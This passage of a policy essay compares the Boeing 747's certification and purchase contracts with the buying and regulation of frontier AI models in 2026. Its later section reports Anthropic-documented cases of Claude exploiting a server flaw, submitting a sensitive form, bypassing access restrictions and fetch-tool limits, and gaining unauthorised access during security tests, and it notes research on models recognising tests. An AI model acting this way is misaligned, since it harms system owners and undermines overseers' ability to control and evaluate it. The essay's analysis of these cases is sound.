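| US framework and export controls | None made public | The government itself | Yes, in practice | No |
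| Evaluators inside laboratories | No, the scope is agreed | Partly, since the laboratory grants access | No | Yes |

The most obvious difference is that AI models have no comparable test. Boeing knew it had to evacuate the aircraft within 90 seconds, and anyone with a stopwatch could check whether it had. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. In the United States, outsiders do not know what tests a model has to pass. As of early November, the administration was declining to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

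The last column of the table matters most. A government that both regulates AI models and buys them might approve a dangerous model because its own agencies want to use it, or delay a safe one to get better terms from the company that makes it.

The second danger is easy to imagine in Anthropic's case. When the Commerce Department acted in June 2026, the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. No public evidence connects the two, and the department may have had good security reasons. But nobody outside the government can check, because there is no published standard to compare the decision with. A laboratory that wants to release its next model on time also has a reason to accept the government's terms when selling to it.

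The US government was also a customer for the 747. The FAA's data sheet includes four that Boeing built as command posts for the Air Force. The FAA was not fully separate from the rest of the government, since the president appoints its head. It also had a conflict of interest, because until 1996 the law required it to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Boeing was protected mostly by the FAA's reliance on published rules. If the Air Force had wanted to use the FAA to punish Boeing over a contract, the FAA would have had to name a rule that the 747 broke.

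So a fixed test catches bad designs and also makes it harder for a government to use safety approval for other purposes. An agency that buys no AI itself would help too, but less so if its decisions stayed secret and its head answered to the same president as the head of the Pentagon.

The European Commission has less of this problem. It is a minor customer for frontier AI, and the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for defence or national security. It may have a different bias, since the companies it plans to investigate are American, and European governments would like competitors of their own.

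### Would certification work for AI?

People who favour certification can point to December 1969, when Pan Am and Boeing both needed the 747 in service quickly and so were not well placed to judge calmly whether it was ready. The FAA did not have to share their hurry. Certification also puts the burden of proof on the maker. Boeing had to show that the 747 was safe before it could carry passengers, whereas the Commission has to find a reason to act against an AI model that people may already be using.

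The process was also somewhat flexible. The FAA wrote special conditions for features it had not seen before, allowed training flights before full approval, and changed the inspection rules when engines failed. Plausible equivalents for AI are extra tests for a new ability, limited release to people who know the risks, and closer monitoring after an incident.

The objection is that certification depends on a settled design and known ways of failing. Every 747 was close enough to the ones Boeing had tested for the results to apply, and the FAA had to approve important changes. An AI laboratory may update a model several times a year, and customers connect it to tools and data that the laboratory has never seen. Testing the model alone may reveal little about what it will do with them.

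Knowing how a system fails matters even more. The inspections of 1970 worked because investigators had traced the damage from blade to vane to disk, and knew that a crack would be visible in time. For many of the failures people fear most from AI, such as a model deliberately hiding what it is doing, nobody yet knows what the first sign would look like. A fixed test could therefore give false comfort, because laboratories would train their models to pass it and might learn little about anything else.

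Certification can also fail for familiar technology. The FAA approved the JT9D before anyone knew how its blades would hold up in airline service, and it approved the 737 MAX without learning everything Boeing knew about MCAS. A regulator depends heavily on the maker to report bad results. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see some of those results for themselves, so they are more valuable than their lack of power suggests.

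The objection is strong against a single fixed test but much weaker against the rest of certification. Even without a settled design, a government can require evidence from the maker before release, publish its reasons for stopping a model, and keep that decision away from the officials who buy models. It could begin with failures that people understand, such as an agent getting out of its test environment. Before each release, it could require a laboratory to show that its latest model cannot do this.

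## How rival buyers and makers limit one customer's power

Other airlines had a say in how many seats the 747 should have, because Boeing could not recover its costs without their orders. The FAA did not, though it could refuse to approve the aircraft. Between them, the airlines asked Boeing for changes, paid another manufacturer to build something different, and bought what Pan Am had bought. If they had done only the last, one airline's guess about the future would have become the whole industry's.

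### How fast Pan Am's share fell

Pan Am was the 747's only customer for a few months. By July 1966, five other airlines had ordered 28 aircraft by Heppenheimer's count, which reduced Pan Am's share of orders to 47 percent. By the roll-out in September 1968, 26 airlines had ordered the 747, or 27 if Museums Victoria is right that the 26 did not include Pan Am.

| Date | Pan Am's 747s | All 747s | Pan Am's share |
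|---|---|---|---|
| April 1966, on order | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| July 1966, on order | 25 | 53 | 47% |
| January 1970, on order | 33 | 186 | 18% |
| 1968 to 2023, built | 25 (first order only) | 1,574 | 1.6% |

These percentages measure Pan Am's importance as a customer, but its effect on the design lasted much longer because Boeing had settled on the wide body and raised cockpit before any other airline ordered. Later customers could ask for changes, as BOAC did about noise, but it was too late to ask for a different aircraft.

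### Why other airlines followed

Pan Am's rivals had a reason to copy it even if they disagreed with its decision. Because most fares were fixed, an airline with older and smaller aircraft could not win back passengers by cutting fares. Spencer explains in *Technology, Economics, and Corporate Strategy in US Air Transportation, 1946-73* that airlines instead competed through their equipment and number of flights.

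The same thing had happened in 1955, when Pan Am ordered the first American jets. TWA needed jets to compete with it across the Atlantic. TWA could also fly them between the American coasts, so American Airlines had to order some too. Spencer quotes an airline executive who said his company ordered jets as fast as it could, then asked its engineers and economists to "prove we had made the right decision".

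Other airlines copied Trippe's lounge. By December 1971 American had put a piano bar in the economy cabin of all 16 of its 747s, according to HuffPost. By 1972 most airlines with 747s had taken out seats to make room for economy lounges, and they did the same on newer and smaller jets. Removing the seats probably cost them little, since they could not fill them anyway.

Pan Am wanted foreign airlines to buy the 747 too, so that their governments would let Pan Am's 747s in. Spencer says a government might bar a new type of aircraft as "too heavy", then drop the objection once its own airline had one. But when TWA tried to arrange "test flights" before Pan Am's first 747 service, Pan Am objected and Boeing took its side, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation.

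Early buyers that kept an aircraft from their rivals had less success. In the early 1930s United Airlines, which had corporate ties to Boeing, bought Boeing's new 247, the first modern airliner. TWA tried to buy the 247 too, but Boeing turned it away. TWA then took its own specification to Douglas, which built the DC-2. The DC-2 was larger and faster than the 247, and United was soon at a disadvantage.

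Howard Hughes made a similar mistake in the 1950s. According to *The Jet Makers*, he ordered the General Dynamics 880 for TWA on condition that nobody else could buy one for a year. General Dynamics lost sales because of the delay, and Boeing brought out a competing jet, the 720. Pan Am gave up some of its advantage by helping Boeing sell to rival airlines, but this made those airlines less likely to pay for something better.

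### Did the other orders confirm the design?

If five airlines had each studied their traffic and concluded that they needed more than 350 seats, their orders would have been strong evidence for the 747. If they ordered mainly because Pan Am had, the orders brought Boeing money but little new information, since they relied on Pan Am's forecast.

There is good evidence that other airlines copied Pan Am. Aviation Week reports that many airlines did not share Pan Am's view of the 747 and worried about its size, but Trippe's ambitions forced many competitors to follow. Lufthansa was one of the earliest buyers, yet its engineers called the aircraft "the end of an old" era in internal memos. They had wanted a cockpit for two pilots, which Boeing did not provide until the 747-400, about 20 years later.

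Airlines were competing over the number of flights, so they replaced their old jets with wide-bodies one for one, even though one large airline calculated that a 747 needed 83 more passengers than a 707 to break even. By 1973 wide-bodies supplied over 30 percent of US airlines' capacity and flew with only 45 percent of their seats filled. American took eight of its sixteen 747s out of service, selling two and storing the other six.

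Airlines did better when they could cut capacity together. In 1972 the Civil Aeronautics Board let United, American and TWA agree to limit capacity on four long routes, and load factors there rose by 16 percent.

Foreign airlines provide the best evidence that the design was sound. Qantas flew nothing but 747s from 1979 to 1985, and British Airways at one point had 57 of the 747-400 alone. Orders peaked in 1990, at 122 aircraft, long after any airline needed to keep up with Pan Am. The early orders from American domestic airlines look mostly like copying. Airlines with long international routes, like Pan Am's, needed a very large aircraft, though many of them bought a version that Boeing had spent two decades improving.

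### The smaller jets and the later 747s

Frank Kolk, American Airlines' vice-president of engineering, saw in April 1966 that the 747 was far too large for his airline. He proposed a jet with a wide cabin and the new turbofan engines, but only 180 to 200 seats. It had to be able to take off from New York's LaGuardia with a full load of passengers, and to fly nonstop from Chicago to Los Angeles.

Kolk then had to bargain with other airlines, something Trippe had largely avoided. Eastern, TWA, United and Delta wanted a bigger aircraft with three engines. American accepted the larger size as long as the aircraft could still use LaGuardia, and the five airlines agreed on common requirements. Lockheed designed the L-1011 to meet them, and McDonnell Douglas designed the DC-10, which people in the industry called the "Kolkmachine".

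In February 1968 American Airlines ordered 25 DC-10s, the same number as Pan Am's first order for the 747. By January 1970 airlines had ordered 382 DC-10s and L-1011s, according to Time, more than twice the number of 747s ordered. Based on Spencer's figures for 1973, the three engines of a DC-10 or L-1011 cost about $117 per flying hour to maintain, compared with about $260 for a 747's four engines.

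This correction was real but expensive. *The Jet Makers* describes the two jets as so similar that Lockheed and Douglas fell into a price war in 1968. Both jets then entered service when airlines already had too many seats. The manufacturers had built nearly the same aircraft because they were trying to please the same five customers, so airlines could choose their supplier but had little choice of design.

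The new jets also ended Pratt & Whitney's near-monopoly. General Electric won most of the DC-10's engine business, and Rolls-Royce supplied the engines for the L-1011.

Boeing corrected the 747 itself more slowly. It sold the first version designed for a mix of passengers and freight to the Belgian airline Sabena, and built another with more than 500 seats for short flights in Japan. Pan Am requested the shortened 747SP, which could fly nonstop from New York to Tokyo. The most successful version was the 747-400, whose 694 deliveries made up 44 percent of all 747s. Later customers therefore had a good deal of influence, but within the limits of a body that Boeing had designed around Trippe's freight containers.

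### Competition among AI developers in late 2026

A company that dislikes an AI model can often try another the same day, while an airline that disliked the 747 in 1966 had to wait about five years for the DC-10.

An AI customer also has more suppliers to choose from. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight of them offered the best performance available at some price, compared with two about three years earlier, and a model usually kept that position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

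Fewer companies compete at the very top, since the OECD's eight can include developers that sell modest models cheaply. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. In May 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another on a capability index from Epoch AI, a research institute. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by an average of eight points.

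Epoch AI equates those eight points with a four-month lag, but other measurements show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months in a test of visual reasoning and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind.

The choice of test explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate is probably closer to what a customer would notice. A customer that left the leading laboratories for open models would therefore give up four to ten months of progress.

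### How easily customers can switch

Business customers change suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent of businesses' spending on models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). OpenAI had led two years earlier. Small companies also use open-weight models as an alternative. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, estimated an 80 percent chance that a start-up seeking his firm's money was using a Chinese open-weight model.

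The OECD warns that as companies build AI agents into their computer systems, security concerns may make it harder to switch suppliers and may favour those that sell everything together. Interconnects, whose author builds models, finds that customers stay with a model more than most coverage suggests.

AI laboratories can also refuse customers, as Boeing did when it turned TWA away and TWA found another manufacturer. Anthropic's terms forbid using its models to build a competing product. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was about to buy, and later OpenAI itself. Windsurf's customers could still use other models, but a company that depends on one laboratory has little influence over what that laboratory builds.

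Ownership may also narrow the choice. Brookings points out that Cursor, under SpaceX, has an incentive to favour the company's own model, Grok.

### Concentration in chips and cloud computing

The companies that supply the laboratories face much less competition. The OECD reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips most developers use for AI, and that three companies had 74 percent of the cloud computing market.

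Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. American competition authorities' 2023 guidelines classify a total above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The three leading laboratories' shares of business spending give 40² + 27² + 21², or 2,770, before counting smaller companies. Nvidia's share alone gives 8,100, but that figure exaggerates its power over AI because it leaves out other kinds of chips, such as those Google and Amazon design for themselves.

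In 1965, Pratt & Whitney's hold on airliner engines was about as strong as Nvidia's on AI chips, but Nvidia has proved harder to displace. The European think tank cep found that competition between AI models had become stronger than it had expected, but that Nvidia's dominance had grown despite competition from Google's chips. Developers have written a great deal of software for Nvidia's processors, which makes it hard to switch to other chips.

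### Can one buyer steer a laboratory that has rivals?

Suppose a customer supplies a share *s* of a company's revenue and will leave unless the company changes its product in a way other customers dislike. The company loses *s* if it refuses, and *x* × (1 − *s*) if it agrees and a fraction *x* of its other business leaves. It therefore keeps more revenue by agreeing only if *x* is smaller than *s* ÷ (1 − *s*).

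| Customer | Share of orders or revenue | Other business the maker could lose before agreeing stopped paying |
|---|---|---|
| Pan Am, July 1966 | 47% | 89% |
| Pan Am, January 1970 | 18% | 22% |
| Each of Anthropic's two largest customers, 2025 | 12% | 14% |

In July 1966, giving in to Pan Am made sense for Boeing unless it would drive away almost nine-tenths of its other orders. For Anthropic, keeping one of its largest customers would be worth losing at most about a seventh of its other business, and those other customers can leave quickly. This calculation ignores differences in profit, and a laboratory can sometimes avoid the choice by making a special version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But it supports the view that rivalry makes one commercial buyer unlikely to be able to steer the main model.

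Competition between laboratories does less to limit one customer's power if they all face the same pressures. The DC-10 and L-1011 came from competing manufacturers but were nearly the same aircraft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now sell coding tools and other products to businesses. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products must bring in $650 billion a year to give investors a 10 percent return on AI infrastructure spending. Every laboratory therefore has a reason to pursue the customers who pay most.

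The laboratories' suppliers and investors also overlap. In 2024 the UK's competition authority found more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships*. The same few companies therefore have interests across the industry, but this doesn't show that they have asked for the same kind of model.

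Similar products are weak evidence that AI laboratories face the same pressure from customers, because laboratories also copy one another and use similar methods. A better test would be to compare a laboratory that earns most of its money from consumers with one that earns most of it from businesses. If customers shape development, the two should improve at different tasks, even when their overall scores are close.

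Researchers could also look for needs that every laboratory neglects. Airlines that wanted a smaller aircraft than the 747 had ordered one 22 months after Pan Am signed its contract. If customers will pay for a skill and some laboratory soon provides it, rivalry is working. If the skill is technically feasible but all the leading models stay poor at it for several generations, common pressure on the laboratories becomes a more likely explanation.

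Chinese developers offer another comparison because they have mostly different investors and less access to Nvidia's best chips. If their models have the same strengths and gaps as American models, American investors and suppliers are probably not the main cause. But some developers train their models on the output of competitors' models, which could make the models similar regardless of what investors and customers wanted.

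## Whether a buyer can specify what it will get

Having several suppliers lets a customer refuse a model it dislikes, but doesn't by itself let it specify in advance what it would accept. Pan Am could do this for the 747 because it and Boeing agreed on what speed, weight and range meant and how to measure them. An AI buyer would need similarly agreed terms and measures to put in a contract.

### How Boeing's guarantees worked

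A performance guarantee starts with a number, such as Mach 0.90 for the 747's cruising speed. Engineers calculate from the drawings whether the design should reach that number, and the buyer can work out what reaching it would be worth. According to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *1966 Coming Into Focus*, Pan Am "flew" a fleet of 747s over trial routes in a computer simulation.

Someone later has to measure the real aircraft. Blake and Borger recall that every figure for the 747's weight was estimated or calculated until a finished aircraft was weighed. Boeing weighed one of Pan Am's on 3 March 1969, almost three years after the contract. On 26 October, Pan Am's Scott Flower flew another to check the cruise guarantee while Bill Hibbs, a performance engineer, collected the data.

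If the aircraft falls short, the contract gives the buyer a remedy. Pan Am held back part of the price over the engine mountings, and Boeing supplied 12 engine housings to help the airline make the change. But the guarantee did not cover the passenger entertainment system, which Pan Am had bought itself. When the system had problems, Pan Am had to resolve them with the supplier.

Boeing also reduced the wing's planned sweep from 40 degrees to 37.5, and the guaranteed speed fell from Mach 0.90 to 0.877. In service, airlines normally flew the aircraft at about Mach 0.84. Compared with Mach 0.90, a flight of 5,100 nautical miles in still air took about 15 minutes longer at the lower guaranteed speed and about 42 minutes longer at the normal cruising speed.

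Airlines often fly below an aircraft's fastest cruising speed to save fuel, so the last of these figures was not a broken promise, but it does mean Pan Am had bargained over a speed it would seldom use. Still, everyone could see how much the promise had changed and what the change would cost.

### What scaling laws predict

An AI buyer might try to specify a model's pretraining loss, its scores on fixed tasks, or its behavior in open-ended use. Loss is the easiest to predict but the furthest from what a customer wants.

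Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity.

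A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as a laboratory uses a bigger model, more text and more compute. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes it, the fall follows a predictable curve. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters in the model and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. No amount of training can reduce the loss below *E*. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows.

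*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the values that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from more than 400 models: *A* is about 406.4, *B* 410.7, α 0.34 and β 0.28. The table starts with a model of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, then repeatedly doubles both. Each step takes about four times as much compute, because compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Predicted loss above the floor |
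|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.247 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 4× | 0.200 |
| 280 billion | 5.6 trillion | 16× | 0.163 |
| 560 billion | 11.2 trillion | 64× | 0.132 |

The first fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.047 and the third by only 0.031. A laboratory can calculate these reductions before it pays for the training, much as Boeing could estimate an aircraft's weight from drawings.

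The estimates can also go wrong in a similar way. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula and found problems with the original values, so the table is only an illustration. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts poorly for training runs much larger than those used to fit it, and that the errors grow with the difference in size. This is a problem for a buyer because the model it wants to specify is usually larger than any that exists.

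### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a measure that laboratories could share when setting safety standards. The published losses also show how well a buyer could have predicted even this quantity, though Pachocki was not writing about sales contracts.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the figures. The last column below converts each loss into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

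| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

METR analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper reports that the record covers 13 models, tested on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend changed in February 2026. It then fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

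A buyer relying on the earlier trend would have expected a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 to take a little over three years. At the new rate it takes between five and six months.

The faster fall may mean that OpenAI found better training methods, since a scaling law assumes that the method stays the same. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong contributor gw thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. If so, the fast progress may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

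A contract would also have to specify the test text and how to divide it into tokens, because both affect the result. OpenAI's test text is its own private code, so a customer cannot use it to check the figure, whereas Pan Am could check the plane by putting its own pilot in the cockpit.

### From loss to useful work

Even a reliable loss figure would leave most of the product unspecified. After pretraining, laboratories use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and successful work. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came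 from reinforcement learning.

Mowshowitz makes the same point about a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but differed little in loss, so he attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to later training and the shift to reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much of models' progress their loss doesn't capture. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose about 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. He is unsure whether this holds for closed models. If it does, a customer that specified loss would specify only about half of what makes new models better.

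Loss sometimes improves faster than scores do. In 2026, OpenAI's loss record broke from its trend, but two broad capability indices stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

The deeper problem is that nobody has a formula for predicting a model's abilities from its loss, the measure of how badly it predicts the next token. When Boeing said the 747 was 20,000 pounds overweight, Pan Am could work out how many passengers it would have to leave behind and how much money it would lose. GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of 40 percent, and a model that gave the right token 47 percent produced groundbreaking mathematics. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes,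 says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Instead of loss, a customer could specify a score on the work it wants done. This is closer to a guarantee of an aircraft's range or speed, but tests of AI models become less useful over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A buyer can't use a test that the best models nearly always pass to tell which one is better, and a high score proves little if the test has leaked into the training data.

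A high test score may also overstate how often an AI agent does acceptable work. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, uses automatic checks to decide whether an agent has solved a software problem. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. An agent that passed on 80 percent of the problems might therefore do acceptable work on only about 40 percent.

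The best option is probably a private test made from the customer's own work and marked by its own experts. An insurer could collect 400 old claims and require a model to handle 95 percent of them correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 95 percent would usually score between 93 and 97 percent by chance, so the contract would need to allow for this or use more claims. The insurer would then have a target, a way to measure it and grounds for a remedy if the model fell short. But neither side could reliably calculate the score before the model was trained, so few laboratories would want to promise it.

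### What AI contracts promise

Standard AI contracts omit most such promises. In 2025 leading laboratories' business terms largely disclaimed any guarantee that a model's answers would be correct. OpenAI and Anthropic did offer to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. For some services, providers also guaranteed availability, typically 99.9 percent, and offered credit against the bill if they missed it.

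That last promise works much like one of Boeing's. It allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, both sides can measure it, and the provider compensates the customer for a shortfall. But it covers only whether the model answers, not how well, as if an aircraft guarantee covered whether the engines would start but not how far the plane could fly.

Large customers may negotiate better terms in private. Laboratories also let many business customers keep using a specific dated version of a model for a while, so they can test a fixed product. This is more like inspecting a finished aircraft than ordering one from drawings.

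Microsoft and OpenAI's original agreement was much more ambitious. It gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

The clause was almost the reverse of a performance guarantee, because Microsoft would lose rights if the product became good enough. The seller also got to judge when that had happened. The definition gave Microsoft little protection, because people can disagree about what counts as "most" work and how autonomous a system has to be.

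The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. This financial test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures commercial success. A brilliant product would fail if OpenAI gave it away, even though a dull one with a billion subscribers might pass.

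In October 2025 the companies revised the clause so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel took the decision away from the seller, and the longer rights made the decision matter less, but the revision did not give the panel a test to apply.

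The companies have rewritten their terms since then, so the panel may no longer have this role. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, reports that Microsoft became free to compete directly with OpenAI, and Malik describes another revision in July 2026. Microsoft, even with its money and lawyers, could not write a lasting definition of the most important thing it was buying.

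### Conduct that nobody had specified

A model can do the job a customer ordered and still behave in ways the customer would have forbidden. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes Claude doing this on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

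Most of these cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). When Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Customers want persistence when the obstacle is a bug in their own code, but a contract that rewarded only finished tasks might encourage more of it in cases where Claude should stop.

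Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of these failures by stating more clearly which targets, actions and parts of the network were allowed. But it also says that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. A buyer could and should require a model to respect access restrictions, but it would probably not think to ban link shorteners until a model had used one.

Rare misconduct is also hard to test for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A scan of roughly 141,000 records of such tests found three of the four cases, or about one per 47,000 records. At that rate, a customer that ran 1,000 independent trials under similar conditions would have about a 98 percent chance of seeing no incident. It would need about 141,000 trials for a 95 percent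 chance of seeing at least one.

Those incidents happened because Claude's testers told it that it had no internet access when, by mistake, it did. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, and Anthropic found no other cases as serious when it searched about 481 million records. Still, a customer would learn very little about behaviour this rare from a short acceptance test.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and 36 tests of capability. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. This makes a good result harder to trust, though it does not show that models behave better than usual when they recognise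 a test.

### Was the 747 any more predictable?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that Pan Am did not know what it was getting either. The Pan Am Historical Foundation calls the 747 the first American programme to combine a completely new airframe with a completely new engine. Pratt & Whitney had not built the engine when Pan Am signed, and no one knew whether airlines could fill so many seats, a risk that Boeing's guarantees did not cover.

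Test flights also did not reveal every fault early enough. Boeing discovered the bent engine casings only after hundreds of hours of flying, too late to fix the first aircraft before delivery, and turbine blades cracked in airline service. The contract apparently did not specify that the reading lights should be unaffected by the film. The 737 MAX is a grimmer example, because airlines had not asked for MCAS and pilots did not know about it.

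For much of what a buyer wants, AI models differ from aircraft only in degree. A model's loss and private test scores are measurable, like an aircraft's weight and speed, but they are harder to predict and less useful once known. Better forecasting could narrow that gap. An AI buyer can also try a finished model before paying much for it, which Pan Am could not do with the 747.

The difference between an aircraft and an AI model is closer to one of kind when a buyer tries to specify conduct. An aircraft has a stated range of speeds, heights and weights, and Boeing could test near the limits because it knew where they were. A general-purpose model has no such range, since a customer can give it almost any task. Testing also doesn't change how a wing bends, but if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, it may behave differently in each, and more testing of the same sort may never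 reveal what it does elsewhere.

The difference between specifying an aircraft and specifying an AI model is partly one of degree, because people can watch models at work and investigate what they find. Companies already depend on staff whose conduct they could never fully specify. They check references, limit what new employees can do, supervise them and dismiss those who misbehave. An AI buyer may learn more from employment contracts than from Pan Am's, although a model that behaves badly, unlike a bad employee, can be at work in thousands of companies at once.

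### How much does it help that models can be retrained?

AI buyers have one large advantage over Pan Am, which is that their product is easier to change after delivery. Boeing could not give the 747 a different fuselage once airlines had ordered it, and even the repair to the engine mountings meant making new parts and fitting them to each aircraft. A laboratory can retrain a model, add a filter or change its instructions, then deliver the new version to every customer at once. If corrections are that easy, buyers have less need for a precise specification at the start.

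But somebody has to notice the fault first. Anthropic did not identify one of the four security incidents, which took place in January 2026, until August, because its first search had missed the relevant records. Even a fix that took a day would have come about seven months after the incident. Retraining also cannot undo what a model has already done, such as submitting a form.

The laboratory then has to show that the correction worked. Pan Am could measure fuel consumption before and after a new mounting was fitted. But a retrained model that stops misbehaving in a test may have lost the tendency or only learned to detect the test. Retraining can also change behaviour the customer liked, so the insurer with 400 claims would have to rerun them after every update.

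A buyer could instead specify how the laboratory must respond when something goes wrong. The contract could require it to report a serious incident within three days, keep records that the customer can inspect, leave the previous version available for six months, and reduce the price for each day of delay. No one would have to predict what the model will do to write these terms. They would give the customer less than Pan Am's contract promised, but Pan Am's experience with its engines suggests that such terms might have helped it too.
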